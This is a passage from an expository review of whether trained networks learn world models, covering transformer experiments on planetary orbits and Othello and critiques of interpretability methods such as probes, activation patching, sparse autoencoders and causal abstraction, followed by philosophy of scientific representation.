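
The comparison with the oracle was also somewhat unfair, because the oracle received the masses. A heavier planet is pulled more strongly but is proportionally harder to accelerate, so its path reveals almost nothing about its own mass, and the force on it cannot be calculated from positions alone. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by giving the transformer two true forces from every test system, which in principle are enough to determine the contribution of the masses. They also trained another transformer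 on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, whose motions around their common centre reveal both masses. That transformer did no better, and symbolic regression gave F ∝ m₁/eʳ. In the test on our own solar system, the masses did not matter because the researchers had scaled each planet's forces to the largest one on its orbit.

Three large language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) also did poorly when given an orbit with ten true forces and asked to fill in the rest. The instructions did not identify the numbers as forces, and the models are now several generations old. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa describes the aim as finding out whether models have so far moved from predictions to world models, not whether they can.

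### Corridors and Othello boards

Vafa and colleagues also applied the yes/no version of the test to two simpler targets. One was a lattice, a corridor like the one above with two to five squares. The other was Othello, a game in which two players place pieces on an eight-by-eight board and turn over each other's pieces. The inputs were lists of moves, and the state was the walker's square in the lattice and the whole board in Othello. They trained five kinds of network to predict the next move: two older recurrent designs (RNN and LSTM), a transformer, and two newer designs (Mamba and Mamba-2). The networks' top prediction was always legal on the five-square lattice and legal more than 99% of the time in Othello.

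For comparison, they applied the same test to untrained networks, which had random weights when given the small datasets. Each cell below gives the untrained network's score, then the pre-trained network's.

| Network | Lattice R-IB | Lattice D-IB | Othello R-IB | Othello D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.35 → 0.57 | 0.75 → 0.80 | 0.23 → 0.63 | 0.99 → 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.46 → 0.78 | 0.72 → 0.92 | 0.44 → 0.56 | 0.68 → 0.61 |
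| Transformer | 0.27 → 0.48 | 0.74 → 0.68 | 0.71 → 0.70 | 0.84 → 0.62 |
| Mamba | 0.26 → 0.57 | 0.77 → 0.87 | 0.30 → 0.68 | 0.93 → 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.24 → 0.62 | 0.79 → 0.86 | 0.47 → 0.65 | 0.90 → 0.69 |

In Othello, pre-training lowered D-IB for every network. Some of that fall is harmless, since the untrained RNN's scores of 0.23 and 0.99 are close to those from coin-tossing. A fairer summary is R-IB + D-IB − 1, which is zero for coin-tossing or a constant answer and 1 for an ideal network. By this measure, pre-training helped all five networks on the lattice. In Othello, it helped the RNN, the LSTM and Mamba, and left Mamba-2 about the same. The transformer's score fell from 0.55 to 0.33, so learning to play legal moves had made it less likely to treat the board as the state. The Othello result is based on limited evidence, though, because the test inputs came from 210 ten-move openings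 that reorder the same moves.

Vafa and colleagues suspected that the networks were grouping boards by their legal moves, since quite different boards can allow the same ones. To check, they split D-IB in two. For the Othello transformer, D-IB was 0.46 between boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 between boards with different legal moves. It was also lower for boards with the same legal moves in all five networks, and the same pattern held on the lattice, where every square except the two ends allows the same moves. When they fine-tuned networks to reconstruct the board, the reconstructions often contained errors, but the incorrect boards frequently allowed exactly the right moves, so the networks had kept roughly what the training task required.

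The probe's scores also need an outside check, and the one that Vafa and colleagues offer does not work. They fine-tuned the networks on questions about the board, such as which player has more pieces, and report that networks with a higher ratio R-IB/(1 − D-IB) did better. They give the correlations without signs (0.48 to 0.96 for accuracy on three questions). The correlations are the same size but negative when recalculated from the published scores of all ten networks, trained and untrained, so networks with a higher ratio did worse. They remain negative without the untrained RNN, whose ratio is extreme.

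Pre-training raised the transformer's accuracy at predicting which player had more pieces in Othello from 75% to 96%, although its R-IB and D-IB both fell. The transformer had evidently learned something useful about the board that a test with arbitrary labels did not detect.

### Did fine-tuning erase the physics?

Fine-tuning a network to find out what it has learned also changes the network. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) repeated the orbit experiment in *The Observer Effect in World Models* to see how much this matters. They kept the pre-trained transformer's weights fixed and trained a linear probe to predict the force from its internal activity. On 50 sets of orbits with conditions outside the training range, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force. After they fine-tuned the whole network, as Vafa and colleagues had done, the correlation was 0.05.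 A linear probe on the raw positions reached only 0.45, so the 0.91 was partly due to the network's processing.

They attribute the collapse to the fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass. In the original training data, stars had many different masses. Fine-tuning changed the deeper layers most, and the neurons that changed most became less correlated with speed and distance but kept their correlation with mass. Fine-tuning can also make a network look better than it is. One network trained on simulated supernovae forecast them badly, and a linear probe's estimates of the gas's internal energy had a correlation of about 0.2 with the true values. Fine-tuning raised that to 0.71 by teaching the network the task.

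This objection refutes the inference that the pre-trained transformer contained no information about force. It is weaker against the original claim, which was about what the network tends to learn. If a network discards its information about distance when it has to predict a force that depends on distance, it has no strong bias towards Newton's law. Internò and colleagues did not recover that law exactly either. Symbolic regression on their probe's predictions gave 1/r² plus a remainder that depends on distance and the star's mass, whereas the true law multiplies the masses by 1/r².

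### Ellipses from a long memory, forces from a short one

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, looked for the cause of the failure in how the transformer received its data. Each of the 7,000 bins started training with its own random list of numbers, so neighbouring bins were as unrelated as distant ones, and the network had to learn which bins were close together. In the published transformer, the best linear map from these lists back to the coordinates had an R² of about 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds.

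In a simpler experiment with sine waves, they measured how the quality of the map depends on the number of bins, V, and the number of training positions, D:

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

By this formula, doubling the number of bins requires about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good. Liu and colleagues call a poor map a "deal breaker", because a network that can't recover distances can't compute a force. That may be too strong, since they examined only the numbers that enter the first layer. Internò and colleagues found that force became easier to read deeper in their transformer, so later layers may partly repair the map.

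One remedy is to give the network the coordinates themselves instead of bins. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found that bins worked better. Liu and colleagues traced the problem to small errors in the continuous coordinates. When a network forecasts many steps from its own output, these errors build up until the predicted planet falls into the star or flies away. In training, they added random errors to the past positions but still had the network predict the correct next position, so it learned to recover from mistakes. With the right amount of noise, continuous coordinates gave better forecasts than bins at every dataset size they tried.

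Even then, the network did not represent force precisely. The last change was to the context window, the number of past positions the network can use. Newton's law fixes a planet's acceleration from its present position, so over a short time step Δ,

r(t + Δ) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δ) − Δ²GM r(t)/|r(t)|³

Here r(t) is the planet's position relative to the star, |r(t)| is its distance from the star, M is the star's mass, and the last term is the effect of gravity. In an example with GM = 1, a time step of 0.2 and a circular orbit of radius 1, the planet moves from (0.980, −0.199) to (1, 0). Without gravity, its next position would be (1.020, 0.199). The last term subtracts 0.040 from the first coordinate, which gives (0.980, 0.199), correct to three decimals. Two past positions are therefore enough to predict the next one if GM is known, and Liu and colleagues set GM to 1 in all their orbits.

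They compared networks with different window lengths, using linear probes for the force and the shape of the ellipse. They described the shape by the two axis lengths and a vector that gives the ellipse's orientation and elongation.

| Context window | R² for force | R² for ellipse | Long forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | 0.999 | about 0.9 | Less accurate |
| 100 positions | about 0.9 | 0.998 | More accurate |

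Between these extremes, longer windows made the ellipse easier to decode and the force harder. Liu and colleagues conclude that the long-window network fits an ellipse to the past positions and continues the curve, as Kepler might have done, while the short-window network computes a force. The difference is one of degree, since an R² of 0.9 is still substantial. The equation above also weakens the evidence for a computed force, because it can be rearranged to give the force from the next position and the last two by addition and subtraction. A linear probe could therefore recover the force approximately from any activity that encoded an accurate prediction and those two positions, even if the network had never computed a force to make the prediction.

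Later work supports parts of this account. Yang (2026), in *Drawing Auxiliary Lines*, also found that a transformer with a 100-position window represented ellipses better than forces. The difference between the two probe scores fell from 0.273 to 0.115 when the input included features describing how the planet and star are related.

Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, used binned coordinates again, on a smaller scale, with 100,000 orbits. They fine-tuned their networks on 25 true forces per orbit and measured the cosine of the angle between predicted and true force, which is 1 when the directions match and 0 when they are at right angles. The average cosine was 0.337 for an ordinary transformer and 0.544 for a version that used positions relative to the star and had an extra training goal linking changes in internal activity to the planet's movement.

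On ordinary forecasts, the version with the best force directions had more than twice the average squared error of a version with a component for the relative motion of the two bodies. But it forecast best on much more elongated orbits and over longer periods. A representation closer to the physics may therefore help most under changed conditions, although the evidence from the force test comes from a single training run.

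### Would anyone ignorant of Newton have chosen the short window?

Liu argues in *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?* that the Keplerian network also has a valid world model, since people catch balls without solving Newton's equations and several theories can serve equally well when the only task is to predict orbits. The abstract of the conference version of *From Kepler to Newton* instead presents only the Newtonian model as "veridical". But for a planet orbiting one star, the ellipse is also correct because it follows from Newton's law. The two networks differ mainly in which quantities are easy to read from them.

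Someone who didn't know Newton's law and chose between the networks by their forecasts would have picked the one with the long window. Liu and colleagues attribute its advantage to noise, since an error in one position has less effect on a curve fitted through a hundred positions.

A general belief that the future depends only on the present might favour a short window without any knowledge of gravity, but it doesn't determine how short the window should be. Two positions are right because forces determine acceleration. In Aristotle's physics, a body moves only while something pushes it, so its speed depends on the present situation, and one position would have seemed enough. The window of two suited orbits whose designers had already fixed GM, but in the solar systems of Vafa and colleagues the mass of the star varies, so a network would need at least a third position to work out how strongly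 the star pulls.

More varied evidence could have given a reason to choose between the networks. Liu points out that continuing a curve fails for chaotic motion, while Newton's laws still apply. A simpler test would be to give the orbiting body a sudden push. For the next 98 steps, a network with a 100-position window would still have positions from before the push in its context, and might fit one ellipse to two different orbits. The short-window network would have no positions from the old orbit in its context after two steps. An experimenter could run this test without relying on any law of gravity. Liu and colleagues did not test orbits outside the training range, and they only speculate that the Newtonian network would generalise further.

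Both experiments also required researchers to know the answer in advance. Vafa and colleagues had to specify the Newtonian state before they could test for it, which they acknowledge as a limitation. They made their discovery about legal moves in Othello by testing a second candidate, which they also had to think of themselves. Liu and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in their probes, which can find a force only if someone supplies the true forces to train them on. An astronomer of Kepler's time could have probed only for ellipses, and would have obtained an R² of 0.998 in the more accurate network.

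## Can looking inside a network establish what it represents?

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a trained network's outputs from its weights and internal activity. One of its four main methods is probing, which Liu and colleagues used to look for forces inside their networks. The other three are changing the activity and watching the output, breaking the activity down into many rarely active features, and matching the network to a simpler causal model. Each method has produced convincing results that later checks undermined, so the value of a finding depends largely on which checks it has passed.

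### Probes and random labels

A probe can succeed because the activity contains the information or because the probe itself is good at learning. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a probe that labels each word in a text as a noun, a verb or another part of speech. The probe may simply learn that "walk" is a verb. It can do this if the activity identifies the word being processed, even if the language model has encoded nothing about grammar.

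Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check. Researchers give every distinct word a random part of speech, so that "walk" might always count as an adjective. They relabel the whole text accordingly and train the same kind of probe on it. The model cannot have learned these labels, so a probe that predicts them well must be doing much of the work itself. The measure is

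selectivity = accuracy on real labels − accuracy on random labels

On parts of speech, linear probes were more selective than multilayer probes of similar accuracy, which supports the habit of keeping probes simple.

Control tasks can mislead too. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works by adding a prompt to the model's input. The probe got 74.48% of the random labels right, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones. By this measure it was the least selective probe tested, although a different test in the same paper had suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on random labels must come from the probe alone. Each random label depends on the word, so activity that identifies words clearly will make the random labels easier to learn. Low selectivity may therefore reflect informative activity rather than an overly powerful probe.

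Researchers now design controls to test for particular shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether copying an internal state from a language model's step-by-step reasoning into another run would succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could score well using only a state's position. One control shuffled the real labels among the states at each position, which kept the link between position and success but broke any other. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for another, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

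Even a highly selective probe shows only that information can be read from the network. Hu and colleagues cite experiments from 2021 in which a probe's accuracy did not reliably indicate how much the information affected the model's behaviour.

### Swapping and removing activity

Interventions, which test whether a network uses information, either remove a component's activity or swap in activity from another input. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate swapping, or activation patching, with landmarks:

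1. Run a language model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and store the activity of one component.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", but give that component the stored activity.
3. If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component probably matters for recalling where landmarks are.

Removing a component can make it look less important than it is. According to Hu and colleagues, when researchers remove attention heads (the parts of a transformer that move information between words), later parts of the network partly compensate, by an amount that varies with the input.

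Swapping a whole component doesn't show which part of its activity carries the information, so researchers often swap along a single direction. Let v be a direction of length 1, and let p_A and p_B be the positions of two activities along it. Swapping from A into B gives

new activity of B = old activity of B + (p_A − p_B)v

Everything at right angles to v stays the same. The output can then change as expected even if the network doesn't normally carry the information along v. Makelov and colleagues showed this, starting with a network small enough to check by hand. It takes a number x, copies it to hidden neurons 1 and 3, and leaves neuron 2 at zero. The output is 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. Neuron 1 is disconnected, meaning it has no effect on the output. Neuron 2 is dormant, meaning it could affect the output but never varies. Only neuron 3 carries x to the output.

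The experimenter can also swap along the direction halfway between neurons 1 and 2. An input of 3 gives the activity (3, 0, 3), and an input of 5 gives (5, 0, 5). Swapping from 5 into 3 produces (4, 1, 3), so the output is 2 × 1 + 3 = 5, the same as if the experimenter had swapped neuron 3. The swap passes the difference between the two inputs from the disconnected neuron to the dormant neuron, which the network never uses.

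Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small, OpenAI's 2019 language model. Given "Anna and Tom went to the market, and Tom gave a coin to", the model usually continues with the name that has appeared only once. Wang and colleagues had earlier traced this to attention heads that signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and to later heads that use the signal to copy the other name. Makelov and colleagues used an optimisation method to find directions that carry the signal. They searched both the residual stream, a running total to which each layer adds its output, and a block of 3,072 neurons in layer 8, where the earlier analysis had found no significant contribution. The neurons pass only 768 numbers to the rest of the network, so at least 2,304 of their 3,072 dimensions are disconnected.

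The model normally makes the correct name about 33 times as likely as the wrong one. The table shows how much of this advantage each swap removed, measured in log-odds. At 100%, the two names would be equally likely on average, and above 100% the wrong name would be more likely.

| Activity swapped | Advantage removed | Answers changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| All 3,072 neurons | −8% | 0.0% |
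| Direction found among the neurons | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Swapping along one direction among the neurons cut typical odds of 33 to 1 to about 6 to 1, even though swapping all the neurons together slightly helped the model. If that direction had carried the signal, removing its disconnected part should have made little difference, but it eliminated most of the effect. The direction in the residual stream passed the same test. The illusion may also explain why earlier researchers could change a fact in a language model by editing weights where the model apparently did not store it.

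Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that directions found by this kind of optimisation still let people predict and manipulate a model's behaviour. That is a good defence if the aim is control, but not if the aim is to learn what a network represents, because the misleading direction works through a route that the network doesn't use unless someone intervenes.

### Sparse autoencoders

Probes need labels and swaps need a hypothesis about what differs between two inputs. A sparse autoencoder needs neither. It is a separate small network that learns to rebuild a model's activity x from a list of features f, most of which are zero for any given input:

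f = σ(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂f + b₂

loss = |x − x̂|² + λS(f)

Here x̂ is the rebuilt activity, σ is a function such as ReLU that keeps the features from going negative, W₁ and W₂ are learned weights, and b₁ and b₂ are learned constants. The function S penalises many active features, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Each column of W₂ is the direction of one feature. In the earlier superposition example, where two neurons held three colours, an ideal autoencoder would find three features, one along each colour's direction. Researchers then name each feature by looking at the inputs that activate it.

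This assumes that a model stores features as directions and uses few at a time. Even if it does, the penalty can favour the wrong features. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) describes a model that encodes three colours and three shapes. A small autoencoder might learn these as six features and represent a blue square with two of them, "blue" and "square". One with room for nine features can give each combination its own feature and use only one at a time. Training rewards this, although the individual colours and shapes are the more basic features.

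Leask and colleagues tested whether autoencoders find a unique and complete list of features that cannot be broken down further. They trained eight autoencoders, with 768 to 98,304 features, on the activity of GPT-2 Small. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest autoencoder, 657 (43%) had no close match in the smallest, where a match meant a cosine similarity above 0.7 between the two features' directions. One unmatched feature responded to the phrase "make sure", and its highest similarity to any feature in the smallest autoencoder was about 0.3. Adding the unmatched features to the smallest autoencoder cut its error by almost 10%, so they captured something it had missed.

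The features in large autoencoders were not basic either. Leask and colleagues took an autoencoder with 49,152 features and trained a second one, with 2,304 features, on its feature directions. The second autoencoder described each direction with about four of its features and accounted for 55% of the variation. A feature for Albert Einstein split into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words that begin with a capital E. A language model given only descriptions of a feature's parts picked out that feature from five options 73% of the time.

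Autoencoders of the same size agreed much better, and 94% of their features matched. The features are therefore far from arbitrary, but the researcher's choice of size partly determines the units of the explanation. This makes a missing feature weak evidence that the model doesn't represent something. If an autoencoder trained on a weather model had no feature for wind shear, the model might still represent wind shear, and a larger autoencoder might find it.

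Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, question whether a network must have one true decomposition. Biologists study cells, organs and whole organisms without asking which level is the real one. Williams and colleagues would judge a decomposition by how well it supports explanation, prediction and intervention. This view makes the Einstein result less of a problem, since "Einstein" and "German scientist" can both be correct descriptions. It helps less with features that a smaller autoencoder leaves out.

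A more basic check is to apply the method to a network that has learned nothing. In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues found that some popular methods for highlighting the important pixels in an image gave similar results for trained and untrained networks. Sparse autoencoders have the same problem. Researchers often have a language model describe each feature from the texts that activate it, and then score the description automatically. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that these scores fail to separate trained transformers from ones with random weights. Text has structure of its own, and a random network preserves some of it, so a feature with a clear description may reflect the text more than anything the model learned.

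### Matching a network to an algorithm

In causal abstraction, researchers propose an algorithm and check whether parts of the network behave like its variables under intervention. For the two staircase networks, suppose the algorithm has a variable u that is 1 if only the top switch is up, a variable v that is 1 if only the bottom switch is up, and an output of u + v. To test whether the hidden neuron h₁ behaves like u, researchers run the network on one input but give h₁ the value it has for another input. They do the same with u in the algorithm and compare the outputs. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps for which the outputs agree.

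With four possible inputs, there are 16 such swaps. Network B's output matches the algorithm's in all 16, and Network A's matches in 6. One swap where Network A fails to match is when both switches are down and h₁ takes its value from the case where only the bottom switch is up. Network A outputs 1, while Network B and the algorithm output 0.

In a larger network, a variable may be spread over many neurons. Researchers therefore train an alignment map, a reversible function that turns the activity into new coordinates. They swap some of these coordinates and convert the result back into activity. They usually use linear maps, assuming that the network stores each variable along straight directions. The definition of causal abstraction does not require linearity, and some evidence suggests that networks store certain concepts in more complicated ways.

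Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without such a restriction, under their assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm for the same task by some map, which makes a match uninformative. The main assumptions are that every layer keeps different inputs distinct, that some activity in each layer could produce any output, and that the network solves the task. Roughly, the map can then compute which input produced the activity, run the algorithm on that input, and produce activity that makes the network give the algorithm's answer. The result does not apply to Network A, which does not keep different inputs distinct. Its activity is (1, 0) whether only the top or only the bottom switch is up, so no map could recover u from it.

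The theorem does not show whether anyone could find such a map in practice, so Sutter and colleagues tried to find one. They trained a small network to take two pairs of items and answer yes if the items were equal in both pairs or in neither, and no if they were equal in only one. With linear maps, the match to a sensible algorithm got much worse in the third layer, as earlier researchers had found. With more powerful maps, the match was nearly perfect in every layer, and it exceeded 80% even for a network with random weights.

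They then tested Pythia, a family of open language models, on the task with the two names. Only the larger models they tested, with 160 and 410 million parameters, had learned it. Powerful maps nevertheless matched the algorithm to models of every size, and the match was 100% for models with random weights. In the 410-million-parameter model, a map with eight layers fitted almost perfectly at every stage of training, although the model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 steps.

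These results don't rule out a more careful version of the method. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only once the 410-million-parameter model had finished training, and their success roughly followed the model's own. The powerful maps failed on test sentences with names absent from their training data, which suggests that they had fitted particular names. A match is more convincing if the map is simple and still works on inputs unlike those used to train it. Yet Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how simple a map should be. Their linear maps also sometimes did better than the model itself, so even these may have learned part of the task.

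### Forty-five thousand explanations of one small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual standards identify a single explanation even when researchers can check every candidate. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. They then looked for circuits, parts of the network that can compute the function with the rest removed.

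They found 85 perfect circuits. For each one, they listed the ways to read its neurons as logic gates, such as "and" and "or", that fitted the activity. Each circuit had 536 such readings on average, or about 45,500 in all. They also started from two algorithms and looked for places in the network that matched them under intervention. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in 159 different ways.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. None of the networks had exactly one explanation. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but the decrease levelled off after four tasks. In a bigger network that told handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that worked.

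The totals probably exaggerate the problem, since two circuits can count as different when one has a single extra connection. The finding that two different algorithms both matched the network perfectly is harder to dismiss, because interventions should have told them apart. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter standards, such as requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's states and justify any omissions, but they don't show that this would leave only one explanation. They also doubt that an explanation always needs to be unique, since physicists use both Lagrange's and Hamilton's formulations of classical mechanics, which describe a system in different terms and make the same predictions.

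### Why a good score is not enough

The misleading direction in GPT-2, the features of a random transformer and the algorithms matched to untrained models all scored well. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that this is a general problem. A score, such as the effect of a swap or the accuracy of an alignment, measures what happened in an experiment. It supports a claim about the network's mechanism only under what Lin and Liu call identification assumptions, for instance that the swap did not activate a dormant route.

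They examined ten well-known papers on the four kinds of method. None had a section on its identification assumptions, although six discussed them in part. Five used a score in place of such assumptions, and three more did so partly. The only two that clearly distinguished scores from assumptions were critiques of existing methods, one of them by Makelov and colleagues.

This evidence is suggestive at best. Lin and Liu picked the ten papers by hand, and one person did all the coding. They also had two people code 30 papers, who found no dedicated section in any of them, but these coders read only abstracts and basic details such as title and venue, which can't show whether the full paper has such a section. Lin and Liu are also not always careful with details. They say that about a third of the features in Leask and colleagues' larger autoencoder were missing from the smaller one, but the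 published figure for the two smallest autoencoders is 43%.

The argument doesn't depend on the counts. Economists who claim that a policy caused an effect have to state the assumptions behind the claim, such as that the people affected did not differ in other relevant ways from the comparison group. Lin and Liu ask interpretability researchers to do the same by saying whether a claim is causal, naming the strategy behind it, listing the assumptions, testing at least one, and explaining what would change if the assumptions failed. They concede that this could become boilerplate. It also would not have revealed the illusion in GPT-2 by itself, because someone still had to think of a dormant route and test for it.

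### Five principles from neuroscience

Neuroscientists have struggled with similar inferences for decades, and Hu and colleagues draw on their experience for five principles:

1. **Treat the unit of explanation as a hypothesis.** A neuron, a feature or a circuit may be the wrong thing to study. In the prefrontal cortex, experimenters could still decode what an animal's task required after they had excluded every neuron that responded selectively to it.
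2. **Separate information that is present from information that the system uses.** This is the difference between readable and used.
3. **Separate having an effect from having a particular role.** When experimenters briefly silence one brain region in zebra finches, the birds' singing suffers at once, but after permanent damage to the same region it recovers. The brief silencing had disturbed other regions as well, so its effect did not reveal what the region itself does.
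4. **Work out how the roles fit together.** In mice preparing to move, activity on one side of the motor cortex quickly recovered from a brief silencing, but not if experimenters had silenced both sides. This suggested that each side can sustain the plan and restore it in the other.
5. **Look for what stays the same, then go back to the first principle.** If a pattern survives retraining or a change of model size while its components change, the pattern may be the better unit of explanation.

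With all five, the result also depends partly on how researchers measured it. For instance, the outcome of activation patching can vary with the replacement input and the score they choose.

The principles don't include a standard for how much evidence is enough, and nobody has shown that following them leads to a unique explanation. They are mainly useful for choosing the next experiment. After a successful swap, a researcher should ask what the component is supposed to do, predict which later quantities should change and which should not, and check both predictions. In the toy network of Makelov and colleagues, recording the hidden neurons as well as the output would have revealed that neuron 2 took a value it never has in normal use.

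### What has held up

The signal for name order in GPT-2 Small is among the better-supported findings. Wang and colleagues first located it by studying whole attention heads. Makelov and colleagues then found one direction for it in the residual stream by optimisation, and another by calculating which change in the stream would most shift the later heads' attention from one name to the other. A swap along the second direction removed 111.5% of the correct name's advantage, and still removed 106.5% without the disconnected part. The calculation relied on how the later heads work and not on the model's final answers, so the two searches were unlikely to share a mistake. The result covers only one kind of sentence in a small, old model.

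Other findings have survived changes to the model itself. Hu and colleagues cite two 2024 studies in which the algorithm carried out by a group of components stayed fairly stable across training, tasks and model sizes, even when the components themselves changed. They also cite a 2026 study of independently trained autoencoders, in which individual features were often unstable but the subspaces they occupied (the sets of directions they span) were reproducible. That instability contrasts with the 94% agreement that Leask and colleagues found for single features, though the two studies may have measured matches differently.

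In both cases a larger pattern was more stable than its parts. This is encouraging for understanding how networks work, because an algorithm or a subspace may matter even if no single neuron or feature does. But networks trained on similar data could also agree because they all learned the same shortcut, so we can infer little about the world outside the network from stability alone.

### Readable, used or corresponding

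What a method can establish depends on which kind of claim someone wants to make about a representation.

| Method | Readable from the activity? | Used by the network? | Corresponds to the target system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Yes, with suitable controls, for any quantity that researchers can label | No | No |
| Removing or swapping activity | Only indirectly | Yes, if the change doesn't create a route that the network normally leaves unused | No |
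| Sparse autoencoder | Suggests candidates without labels, but can miss features or combine them | Only if researchers also intervene on the features | No |
| Causal abstraction | Yes, if the alignment map is simple | Yes, if a simple map also works on new kinds of input, though other algorithms may fit equally well | Only if separate evidence shows that the target works like the algorithm |

The last column is mostly empty because all four methods examine the network rather than the target. A probe uses labels from the world, but it shows only that the network's activity varies with them. Williams and colleagues separate the vehicle of a representation, such as a direction in the activity, from its content, which is what the direction stands for. A direction that reliably responds to cats might stand for cats or for anything shaped like a cat, and a probe trained only on photographs of cats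 and cars could not distinguish these possibilities.

Causal abstraction comes closest to testing correspondence, because researchers can take the algorithm from a description of the target. The match between Network B and the algorithm with u and v links Network B to the staircase only because u and v also describe the currents in the staircase's two wires. Without such a description, an algorithm that fits the network is only a hypothesis about the target.

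## Does a learned model represent its target, or only predict it?

Comparing an algorithm inside a network with a mechanism in the world makes sense only if the inside of a network can represent the world, and some philosophers of science doubt that it can. Philosophers of science hold that a model that represents a target system lets people learn about the target by reasoning about the model, which they call surrogative inference. Engineers do this when they find a weak joint in a scale model of a bridge and reinforce the same joint in the real one. If a network doesn't represent its target in this sense, its predictions can still be right or wrong, but nothing inside it could be an accurate or inaccurate account of the target, so only its predictions could be validated.

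AlphaFold 2 is a useful test case. A protein is a chain of linked amino acids, called residues, that folds into a particular shape. The network takes the sequence of residues, along with similar sequences from other organisms, and outputs positions for the protein's atoms. Partway through, it holds 128 numbers for every pair of residues, according to *Sequence-based virtual screening using transformers*, or 1.28 million for a chain of 100. The output is clearly about the protein, but whether these intermediate numbers are too depends on what it takes for a model to represent something.

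### What makes a model a representation?

On substantive accounts, a model represents its target because of some relation between the two. For example, on a similarity account, a ball-and-stick model represents a molecule because it resembles the molecule in the respects that matter, such as the angles between bonds. On a structural account, the pattern of joined balls has to map onto the pattern of bonded atoms. On an account based on denotation, chemists make the black balls stand for carbon atoms, whether or not the two look alike. Kieval points out that most of these accounts also give the model's users a role, since someone has to decide which part of the model corresponds to which feature of the target.

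Deflationary accounts deny that any single relation makes a model represent its target. The philosopher Mauricio Suárez proposed one in 2004 in *An inferential conception of scientific representation*. It sets only two necessary conditions: representation has a direction, from model to target, and the model must allow people to reason about the target. *Deflationary representation, inference, and practice* compares this approach to deflationary views of truth, which describe how people use the word "true" without looking for a deeper property behind it.

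Critics found Suárez's conditions too vague. Khalifa, Millson and Risjord (2022), in *Scientific Representation*, try to make them precise. In their view, a model represents a target if and only if it yields scientifically justified conclusions that answer questions about the target. A conclusion is justified once the scientific community has secured five things, which they call entitlements. They illustrate these with the Lotka–Volterra equations:

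dx/dt = αx − βxy

dy/dt = δxy − γy

With α = 1, β = 0.1, δ = 0.02 and γ = 0.5, for example, x and y stay constant at x = γ/δ = 25 and y = α/β = 10. Nobody could learn anything about animals from this until ecologists interpreted x as a population of prey, y as a population of predators, α as the growth rate of the prey, and so on. They also had to justify this interpretation. The term αx lets the prey multiply without limit when there are no predators, and ecologists argued for decades about whether this was acceptable.

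The table applies the five entitlements to these equations and to AlphaFold 2.

| Entitlement | What scientists need | Rabbits and lynxes | AlphaFold 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The model can answer their questions | Unlimited growth doesn't distort the answer | Atom positions answer questions about shape |
| Characterization | A justified interpretation of the model's elements | x is the number of rabbits, α their growth rate | Available for inputs and outputs, mostly missing in between |
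| Measurement | Reliable values from the target | Estimates from 19th-century fur-trade records | Sequences and structures found by experiment |
| Derivation | The result follows from the model | The algebra above | The network's own calculation |
| No defeaters | No known fact blocks the step from model to target | No epidemic among the rabbits | The protein doesn't need a partner that the input leaves out |

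Khalifa and colleagues anticipate the objection that interpreting x as the number of rabbits amounts to denotation. They reply that the interpretation links x to the words "rabbit population", and that any account of models is entitled to assume that words refer to things. *Smugglers of reference* (Sartori 2026) argues that their account still depends on denotation. The dispute matters little for networks, because both sides need people to interpret the elements of a model, and nobody has done this for most of the elements between a network's inputs and outputs.

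### Is there anything inside to interpret?

Boge thinks that the missing interpretation sets networks apart from ordinary mathematical models. The equation for a damped oscillation can describe a weight on a spring or the concentration of a chemical, and each new use gives the symbols new meanings. If someone reads the inputs of a staircase network as true and false statements instead of switches, the meaning of the output changes too, but the weights still have no meaning because nobody gave them one. By this argument, AlphaFold 2 is about proteins only because people have interpreted its input sequences and output coordinates.

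Researchers have found neurons that respond to edges or colours, which could be taken as evidence that networks represent their targets. Boge answers that models are tools for conscious users, so a network contains no internal model until a scientist constructs one by interpreting it. This may be right about the word "model", but some interpretations are still better than others. If swapping some of the network's activity changes its output as one interpretation predicts, the network would respond that way even if no one had interpreted it.

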